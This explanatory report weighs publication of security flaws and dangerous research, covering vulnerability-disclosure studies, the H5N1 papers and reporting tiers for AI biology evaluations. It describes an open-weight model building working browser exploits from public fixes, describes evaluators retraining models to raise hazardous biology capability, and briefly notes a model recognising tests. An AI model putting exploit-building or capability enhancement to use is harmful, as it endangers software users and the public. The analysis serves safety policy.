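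The study's simplest calculation compares changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret ones. It suggests that publishing a flaw adds 0.74 attacks a day and that patching a known flaw removes 0.48. Both figures are doubtful because the calculation appears to contain a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the table shows a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the effect of publishing drops to about 0.25 attacks a day and the effect of patching almost disappears.

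The regressions don't depend on that table. In one, which allows for lasting differences between flaws, publishing is associated with about 0.11 more attacks per computer per day, and patching a published flaw with a further 0.17. In another, which also accounts for how long the flaw and the patch have been public, publishing still increases attacks, but patching a known flaw cuts them by about 31 a day. The 31 should not be taken literally, since published flaws attracted fewer than one attack a day on average.

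Publication increases attacks in the models, but they differ on whether a patch then raises or lowers the number. The data are also limited, because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks and honeypots can't detect attackers who target a particular organisation. Arora and colleagues also found no clear effect from the availability of attack code, but their estimate was based on a single flaw, so it provides almost no evidence on whether such code is safe to publish.

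Arora and colleagues found that when people published a flaw without a patch, the first recorded attack came 40 days later on average, compared with 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. They infer that attackers learn from the patch, because it shows them what was wrong.

### Telling everyone at once

Few people now propose keeping every flaw secret forever, so it is more useful to compare ways of publishing. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares full disclosure, where everyone learns the details of a flaw immediately, with limited disclosure, which gives vendors and likely targets time to prepare.

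Mitra and Ransbotham used alerts from attack-detection systems that a security firm had installed at its client companies. They matched the alerts from 2006 and 2007 with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and found that after full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the companies. A company that had not yet been attacked also ran a higher risk of its first attack on any given day.

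The total number of attacks did not change, however, according to Bhattacharya's course summary of the paper. Attackers concentrated their activity earlier in a flaw's life and lost interest sooner. Full disclosure therefore did the most harm to companies that were slow to protect themselves. One weakness of the study is that it did not randomly assign flaws to the two kinds of disclosure. People who publish everything at once may find different sorts of flaws from people who wait, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

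### The effect on repair

Publication can also help defenders, which a count of attacks does not measure. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research in which vendors released patches sooner when somebody disclosed the flaw early, and other work showing that a vendor's market value falls after a disclosure. Vendors have less reason to patch a flaw quickly if they can keep it secret.

This matters for interpreting the honeypot results because honeypots record attempted attacks, not successful ones. Attempts could double after publication while harm falls, if most users have installed the fix by then. But many users don't install fixes that quickly. Arora and colleagues also cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who found that a large fraction of users had still not taken adequate precautions weeks after a warning. He later argued that finding and disclosing flaws improves software too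 little to be worthwhile.

The evidence from software supports both the critics' claim that publication increases attacks, at least for a time, and the defenders' claim that it speeds up repair. None of these studies measures both effects in the same units, so they can't settle whether publication reduced harm overall.

### What tips the balance

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written in response to a dispute about publishing AI research, sets out the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

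Shevlane and Dafoe consider both what attackers already have and what they can use. Publishing information adds little if attackers would discover it themselves or get it from one another. Some attackers will never read or understand a technical paper, and others would need equipment and skills that the paper doesn't supply. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps experts who had narrowly missed it, while ready-made code helps people with hardly any skill.

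Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision to publish and have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. They want to avoid the problem that arises when developers judge each open-weight release only against the last one.

Publication helps defenders only if they learn something new from it, people then work on a remedy, an effective remedy exists, and it can reach everyone who needs it. Software meets these conditions well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Locksmiths accused the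 researcher of irresponsibility, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

### Working out the balance

A simple formula can combine these factors. Suppose there are *N* potential attackers, and each would carry out *s* successful attacks if defences did not change. A share *k* of them already has the information, and a share *a* of the rest could use it after publication. Publication prompts defences that stop a share *d* of all attacks, and *d* depends on finding a remedy and getting people to adopt it.

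change in successful attacks = *N* × *s* × [(*k* + (1 − *k*) × *a*) × (1 − *d*) − *k*]

The table applies the formula to two invented cases: a researcher publishing the details of a software flaw, and a researcher publishing detailed instructions for getting a dangerous capability out of a model whose weights are already public.

| | Flaw with a patch | Capability in released weights |
|---|---|---|
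| Potential attackers (*N*) | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks by each, with present defences (*s*) | 10 | 10 |
| Share who already know (*k*) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the rest who could use it (*a*) | 50% | 50% |
| Share of attacks that new defences stop (*d*) | 90% | 10% |
| Successful attacks without publication | 200 | 200 |
| Successful attacks with publication | 60 | 540 |
| Change | 140 fewer | 340 more |

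The attackers are the same in both cases. Publication triples their number, from 20 to 60, so it reduces harm only if the new defences stop more than two thirds of attacks. A patch that nearly everyone installs can stop that many. If only half of users installed it, publishing the flaw would cause 100 extra attacks. For the released weights, the 10% has to come from defences outside the model, such as better-protected targets.

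The result also depends heavily on how much detail the researcher publishes. Suppose the researcher discloses only the model's score on a test of the capability, and 5% of the remaining attackers could use that information. The number of attackers then rises from 20 to 24. With the same weak defences, publication causes 16 extra attacks. It would cause none if defences stopped about 17% of all attacks. A score can therefore be worth publishing when instructions are not, even for a model that nobody can withdraw.

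The formula assumes that defenders would do nothing without the publication and that every attacker is equally dangerous. It also leaves out time, a serious omission because until users install the patch, *d* is zero and the flaw in the first column adds attacks at the rate of 400 over the same period.

### When the fix gives away the flaw

In open-source software, anyone can read a security fix once the programmers add it to the public code, which may be days or weeks before users receive the update. AI models have made that interval more dangerous, because working out an attack from the fix used to take expertise that few people had.

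*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six recent versions of the Firefox browser was released. The model produced a working attack on all six, which were the current versions between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preparation and early trials, so a newcomer might spend far more than $1,000 on a first success.

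The attacks on the most recent versions needed an unpublished flaw in addition to the public fixes. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about the same total spending. Ament and colleagues don't claim that open-weight models favour attackers overall. Anthropic had already reported that its closed Mythos Preview could build attacks from recent Firefox fixes, but anyone can download GLM-5.3.

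Programmers should therefore treat a flaw as public as soon as its fix appears in the code. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had described its fixes as ordinary improvements, but *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model identified which ones concerned security. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to distribute, and then distributing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, which is still slower than the attacks in the experiment.

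Mozilla also plans to stagger some fixes so that attackers see fewer clues to related flaws at once, according to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. This keeps the benefits of open code while briefly withholding a little information. Staggering fixes won't help users who put off installing updates.

### Warning the people who can fix it

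Epoch AI handled the unpublished flaw through coordinated disclosure, the usual compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. The finder tells the vendor privately, and the details become public once a fix is available or an agreed deadline has passed. Epoch AI told Mozilla, which fixed the flaw in the version it released on 27 October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page dates the full report to 29 October.

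Without a deadline, a vendor could delay forever. Arora and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure was the best policy. A limited period of secrecy gives users some protection and still pushes the vendor to act.

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a counterpart to software vulnerability disclosure for newly discovered AI capabilities. With open-weight models, it is hard to decide whom to warn. Before release, the obvious recipient is the developer, which can still withhold the weights. A warning at that stage is the closest AI equivalent to a vulnerability report that reaches the software vendor in time. After release, the warning has to go to people who control other barriers, such as the maintainers of vulnerable software or companies that screen orders for genetic material.

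Those people outnumber the staff of one software vendor, so the secret is more likely to leak. Many of them also can't finish their work by a fixed date. A browser maker can issue a patch in weeks, while a hospital network may need years to replace old equipment. A deadline would still be useful, because officials and companies can otherwise keep an embarrassing finding secret. But the deadline would have to depend on the type of danger. When it expired, the finder could publish the conclusion and withhold the details.

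Closed models can give defenders earlier warning of new capabilities, because open-weight models lag behind them. Epoch AI puts the lag in cyber security at six to seven months. Defenders would lose some of that time if a closed model's developer waited until its product launch to tell them about a new capability.

### Christiano's case for sharing results

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023), who helped set up METR, argues for much more openness. He would share test tasks, the scores of particular systems and detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses. He would also share some information about how to build AI agents when it is hard to separate from the results.

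Christiano's main reason is that people who underestimate a model take too few precautions. A developer may guard its weights poorly because it thinks a theft would do little harm, or trust a test that the model can recognise as a test. Governments respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and without it they may not act until there is a disaster. He thinks that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

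The downside he considers is faster AI progress, since impressive results attract investment and show researchers what to improve. He expects this effect to be modest because published results mostly inform outsiders, and the people driving progress already know what the models can do from working with them. He estimates, in what he calls "a wild guess", that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the downsides.

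That ratio does not apply directly to catalogues of capabilities that criminals or terrorists could use. Christiano is mainly concerned with AI systems escaping human control. He weighs better precautions against acceleration, and doesn't estimate how many attackers would learn something useful from a published result. When the risk is misuse, the people who learn most from publication might include both regulators and would-be attackers who know little about AI.

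His argument about outsiders still applies to open-weight models. Skilled attackers can download a model and test what it can do, but a hospital or a legislature probably won't. Secrecy about its capabilities therefore hinders defenders more than it hinders the most capable attackers. Christiano also argues that silence isn't the safe default, because a policy of limiting public understanding could itself lead to catastrophe. The software evidence supports him on this point, because vendors fixed flaws faster when they couldn't hide them.

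### How far the comparison holds

AI researchers were comparing their release decisions to disclosure in software security long before anyone had tested whether the comparison was sound. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics used the same comparison against OpenAI. One of two students who had replicated GPT-2 pointed out that software security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

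Parts of the comparison are sound. Attackers respond to publications, and respond sooner when they get the details. A short delay can protect people if somebody uses it to prepare. These lessons apply most directly to models that are good at breaking into computers, since the remedy is to repair the software that the model can attack. When a developer reports such a capability, defenders can use the same model, or a better one, to look for the flaws before attackers do.

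The comparison is weaker when the target is a social habit. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which people are unlikely to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection. For such reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Remedies are similarly difficult in biology, where publication can also increase risk by drawing attention to dangerous ideas.

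A register of flaws also helps potential victims, because a company that finds its own software there knows what to update. If a ranking shows which open-weight model scores highest on cyber attacks, an attacker can download that model, but a company still has to find out which of its systems are at risk. The ranking would be more useful to defenders if it also described the kinds of systems the model could break into and the protections that stopped it. The publisher could give this information to the owners of those systems before naming the model.

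## Publishing dangerous biology: from the H5N1 papers to reporting tiers for AI tests

Software researchers can count attacks before and after somebody publishes a flaw. Biological attacks are too rare for that, so the evidence about publishing dangerous biology comes mostly from individual cases. One is an email that al-Qaeda's deputy chief, Ayman al-Zawahiri, sent to the head of the group's military committee on 15 April 1999. He had been reading about biological and chemical weapons, and wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He meant the enemy's frequent warnings that such weapons were easy to make from ordinary supplies.

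### What the al-Qaeda memo can and can't show

The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul during the war in Afghanistan, and quoted it in *The Atlantic* in 2004. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, the group then started a weapons programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

The email is a clear example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The facts were already public, and the warnings made a hostile reader notice them. Zawahiri had picked up a claim about how easy the weapons were to make, and a finding about AI and novices is the same kind of claim. He added that a book had led him to further reading, including articles in leading scientific journals, so a survey written for the public can also lead a hostile reader to the scientific literature.

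But one email can't show how often warnings have this effect. Other hostile groups may have heard the same warnings and done nothing, and they would have had no reason to record it. Warnings also may not have been the cause here. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought al-Qaeda became interested after the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Osama bin Laden had called getting such weapons a religious duty in 1998, before Zawahiri wrote.

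Zawahiri may have had a televised warning in mind. In November 1997 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Bostrom has a separate term, "evocation hazard", for the risk of presenting information vividly. If Cohen's appearance caught al-Qaeda's attention, the case is better evidence against dramatic warnings than against dry technical lists.

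The programme also failed. Its first scientist couldn't obtain what he needed, and his successor's laboratory was abandoned when the invasion began in 2001. Accounts differ on how serious the effort was. A US commission concluded in 2005 that it had got further than intelligence agencies first thought, and a report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes it as a planned attack on the scale of September 11. The warnings may have led the group to try, but it never carried out a biological attack. The email also doesn't show whether the same warnings prompted governments to prepare.

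### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread in humans. H5N1 rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily among them, and until then nobody had known whether it could adapt to spread among mammals. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, submitted his to *Nature*. The findings forced the US government to decide what to publish.

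The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. According to the government's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before. In 2005 it had supported open publication of work that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus.

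The advice wasn't binding, and it depended on the government's promise to find a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as scientists who track flu outbreaks. The journals' editors agreed to consider publishing shortened papers only if this happened. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) records that when the board met again in March 2012, officials still hadn't found a way to do it. By then, the only realistic options were to publish the details to everyone or keep them from nearly everyone.

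By then the authors had revised both papers and clarified their results, including that Fouchier's altered virus could spread through the air between ferrets but was lethal only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the disagreement.

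| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's data? | No. The virus didn't seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes. It spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain |
| Would the data help people who track flu? | Probably, by helping them assess new strains and plan vaccines | Not soon. Natural strains may evolve differently, and looking for the laboratory mutations could distract from them |
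| Would secrecy cause harm? | Yes. Countries where the virus circulates might stop cooperating | Cooperation matters, but publication was unlikely to bring its full benefits soon |

The two sides therefore disagreed more about facts than about principles. All the members accepted that international cooperation was important and that scientists needed a secure way to share sensitive results.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained in a leaked letter that officials had arranged the meeting to produce a reversal. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by CIDRAP, the research centre Osterholm directed, reports his main objections. He said the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the decision affected them. He also objected that the board heard from nobody who did frontline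 surveillance. Experts had told him that without major new resources the data would not fundamentally change how affected countries tracked the virus.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, rejected the charge. In CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), an NIH official replies that the board members were experts themselves, that a World Health Organization official had represented surveillance work, and that Osterholm hadn't commented on the draft agenda. The NIH official answers the charge of manipulation better than the doubt about surveillance. If health workers couldn't use the data, most of the benefit the majority expected would disappear, however fairly NIH had planned the meeting.

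Osterholm called the meeting's classified security briefing one of the most useless he had heard, while NIH said many members had found it thorough. The briefing was part of the basis for a public decision, but nobody without access to it could tell who was right.

Osterholm also warned that Fouchier had already told the board about a further result that wasn't in the paper. He asked how the next decision would differ if each manuscript went only slightly beyond the last. Developers of open-weight models face the same problem when they compare each release only with the one before.

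The government accepted the board's new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* later made the issue containing Fouchier's paper free to read. It was far too early to know whether the board's fears were justified, though the blog emptywheel immediately declared them "entirely unfounded". The benefits were just as uncertain. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about the effects of publication, though it is good evidence of how difficult these decisions are.

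In November 2012 the board tried to describe the research that might justify restrictions. Its criteria were that the results could do substantial harm in the near future, lacked adequate countermeasures, and could be misused with little extra information or unusual skill. It conceded that such decisions rest on judgement. It also suggested delaying publication until countermeasures were widely available, which is useful advice when a danger can't be withdrawn after release.

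### Lists of dangerous experiments

Biologists have also published lists of dangerous kinds of experiment. These are much closer to AI capability lists than the H5N1 papers, which contained methods and results. The US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) named seven "experiments of concern", including making an infectious agent more lethal and making vaccines useless against it. The report proposed that the safety committees already overseeing some genetic research at about 400 American institutions should review such experiments before they began.

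A secret list couldn't have worked this way, because thousands of scientists have to recognise when their own experiments are on it. The same is true of capability lists for AI, because a small developer can't check a model for dangers that only large companies and governments know about.

Officials have continued to publish lists. A US policy of March 2012 told agencies to review research on 15 named pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In July 2026 the government replaced the rules that followed with a policy that denies federal money to "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments likely to produce certain harmful changes in an organism. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) explains that the policy relies mainly on a list of outcomes and can apply to any biological agent, named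 or not. Pannu and colleagues argue for the same change in assessing AI models.

Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, supports the new policy and says that most of its seven categories appeared in the 2004 report. By his reading, the policy would now rule out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, although officials will monitor work that combines AI and biology.

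Rules that list outcomes, like Pannu and colleagues' list of capabilities, are harder to apply than rules that name pathogens. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will confuse people. A more exact list would be easier to follow, but it might also give ideas to someone who wants to cause harm.

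None of the reports and policies described here documents a case in which one of these lists led to an attack or an attempted one. That is mildly reassuring, but none of them was written to investigate whether the lists had been misused, and someone who got an idea from a list might never say so. The al-Qaeda email doesn't help answer the question either, because it was written five years before the first of these lists and refers to warnings in general.

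An effect is also hard to detect when attacks are rare. Suppose the expected number of serious attempts at a biological attack by hostile groups over 22 years was two without the lists and four with them. Even with the lists, there would be about a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer attempts, so publication could have doubled the danger without a noticeable rise in attempts.

The case for publishing these lists therefore rests mostly on what they contain. An experienced biologist learns almost nothing from being told that making a vaccine ineffective is dangerous. A beginner may learn that it is worth trying, but not how to do it. That hazard is small and uncertain, while a public list gives scientists and officials a common standard for deciding which work to review.

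### Three tiers for AI biology tests

Tests of AI models produce much more specific information than these lists contain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts that information into three levels of disclosure in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It describes the tiers as preliminary thinking among its member firms.

| Tier | Who gets the information | What usually stays in the tier | What may move with the result |
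|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question and scientific field; outline of methods; methods and results for public tests; background of any human participants; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and some suppliers | Detailed methods | Full threat models; detailed results and their interpretation; outline of how testers enhanced the model |
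| Private | Those responsible for preventing the harm, such as the developer | Training data; private test sets | Specific vulnerabilities in a model |

Under the tiers, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard. A worrying result usually means sharing an item less widely, so an evaluator who would normally publish an example task should keep it private if it specifies something hazardous. Vulnerabilities can be shared more widely once someone has fixed them, or after a set period (the Forum's example is 12 months).

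The Forum's experts disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their enhancement methods, such as retraining a model or giving it extra software to improve its performance. Many wanted them published. The Forum settled on sharing them through trusted networks, but says that evaluators might publish the number of hours they spent. This exception is especially important for open-weight models, because a model's failure on a worst-case test means little unless readers know how hard the evaluators tried. The hours indicate that effort without giving attackers instructions.

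### A high score for a model that is already public

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a language model called Kestrel in March, and a university team tests the model's knowledge of biology in September. Kestrel scores 84% on a public question set. On the team's private test of solving laboratory problems, it scores 45% as released and 70% after the team retrains it, compared with 50% for experts. The team also finds that one cheap change to the model accounts for most of the improvement.

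| What the team has learned | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The score of 84% on the public questions | Public |
| After retraining, the model beats experts on a private test, so the team rates the risk as high | Public, in outline |
| The team spent 300 hours on retraining | Public |
| The name of the model | Unclear |
| The general kind of retraining | Trusted networks |
| Which laboratory problems the model solves best | Trusted networks, or private |
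| The exact change that raised the score | Private |
| The data used for retraining | Private |

Deciding whether to name the model is difficult because two of the Forum's recommendations conflict. The Forum recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help reduce the danger. But it also says evaluators shouldn't publish that a particular model has an exploitable vulnerability that could greatly increase biological risk, and should withhold findings that point to such a vulnerability until it is fixed.

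Keeping the finding secret "until fixed" makes sense for a closed model, but Kestrel's developer can't change the copies that people downloaded in March. Taken strictly, the advice would keep the finding secret forever. If a safer version counted as a fix, the team could publish as soon as the developer issued one, even though the old copies would be as dangerous as before.

A 12-month limit would end the secrecy, but Kestrel would be no safer by then. It might matter less if stronger open models had appeared, but defences might not have improved at all. Waiting for countermeasures, as the NSABB suggested, therefore suits open weights better than waiting for a fix. It also needs a deadline, as coordinated disclosure does in software.

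Evaluators could also treat Kestrel's general ability differently from the method of increasing it. The score of 70% is a measure of what the model can do, not an overlooked flaw. If several other open models score about the same, attackers learn very little from Kestrel's name, and the team should publish it with the score. If Kestrel is far ahead, the name would direct an unskilled attacker to the best available model, so the team should first warn governments, the companies that host Kestrel and the companies that screen orders for genetic material, then publish the name a few months later.

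Even then, the team would be making a mistake if it kept the name secret permanently, because thousands of people may be building products on Kestrel and the team can't warn all of them in confidence. The team does have good reason to keep the exact change and the retraining data private, with no automatic expiry date, because attackers could use them directly and most defenders don't need them.

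Partial secrecy can also fail by accident. If the team announces it is testing five open models and then publishes results for four, anyone can work out which one caused concern. Evaluators should decide how to report model names before they see the scores.

### What withholding costs

Secrecy about a dangerous result also makes it harder to check. Readers of the Global Risk Index can't examine any tool's rating, and the public couldn't judge the H5N1 security briefing. An evaluator who keeps the details private may have made a simple mistake that an outsider would have noticed. A company could also call a result hazardous because it is embarrassing. The Forum's tiers leave the people who ran the test largely to decide whether a result is hazardous, and the tiers would be more credible if someone independent checked that decision.

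Researchers who can't see one another's work also repeat it. Ten organisations could each spend as much as WMDP cost on a private question set and still be unable to compare their scores. In worst-case testing, duplication also adds risk, because each team has to make another hazardous version of a model, which someone could steal. The Forum suggests that developers might share private test sets through trusted networks, which would reduce both problems.

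Restricted disclosure may exclude some of the people who most need the information. One argument for publishing the H5N1 papers was that countries where the virus circulated would resent the United States for withholding information about a threat to them. Open-weight models spread even more widely than the virus had. A trusted network of large AI companies and a few governments would probably exclude health ministries in most of the world, even though an attacker could download the model in any of those countries.

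Secrecy can also attract attention, as Bostrom warned. Nonlinear, a charity incubator that has summarised the literature on information hazards, notes that nobody knows how often this "Streisand effect" occurs, because successful suppression goes unnoticed. The famous examples therefore can't show that secrecy usually fails, just as the al-Qaeda email can't show that warnings usually attract terrorists.

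However, there is a strong argument for withholding details at first, because publication can't be undone. When evaluators are unsure, a short delay is usually the safer mistake. This supports temporary secrecy, with a named person responsible for ending it, more than permanent secrecy. Evaluators also need a working channel for sharing the details in the meantime. The government tried to restrict the H5N1 papers before it had such a channel, and the plan collapsed within months. AI developers should set up their trusted networks before a model produces a frightening score.

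### Claims that a model can't do something

The Forum reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous capability than when they find it has one. A developer claiming that a capability is absent should give enough detail for outsiders to review the tests. A developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold might publish only the overall level of risk and keep most of the hazardous detail private.

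This rule is sensible, partly because the details of a test that a model failed are usually less dangerous to publish. If a model can't solve a laboratory problem, its answers won't help an attacker solve it. Developers also have a commercial interest in reassuring results, so readers should be more sceptical of a claim of safety than of an admission of danger. For open weights, a false claim of safety is also a more serious error than a false claim of danger.

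OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss was below High capability in biology but withheld the thresholds, so it disclosed too little to support the claim by the standard these experts propose.

The rule has limits, since a full account of evaluators' failed attempts could save an attacker from repeating them. A developer should also date its claim, because later software may make it untrue. If a finding of danger always lets a developer disclose less, reporting one gives it some protection from criticism. The public should at least learn the risk level, the effort spent on testing and what the developer decided to do.

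### Publishing a sample

One proposal from 2024 would reduce the need to choose between secrecy and openness. Developers would share their dangerous-capability tests privately with other developers, governments and outside evaluators. They could also publish a small, partly random selection of the tasks, with transcripts of what the model did.

Random selection is valuable because a developer that chooses its own examples can pick the best ones. Suppose a private test has 400 questions and the developer publishes 20 at random. If 30% of the questions are badly written, the chance that the sample contains none of them is less than one in a thousand. If only 10% are bad, the chance is about 12%. A small sample can therefore reliably expose a test with many bad questions, but it may miss the problem when there are fewer.

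In biology, the sample can't be completely random, because some questions would be too hazardous to publish. Leaving them out makes the test look more harmless than it is, and a developer could also remove awkward questions by claiming they are hazardous. An outside evaluator with access to the whole set should draw the sample and report how many questions it replaced for safety. The developer will also have to replace the published questions as they leak into training data.

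A sample is especially useful for an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power can put the same 20 questions to the same model and see whether the answers match. Readers of a closed model's transcripts have to trust that the company tested the version it sells. Even with open weights, the public couldn't repeat a worst-case test, because the developer would rightly keep the modified model private, so the outside evaluators would have to check that test.
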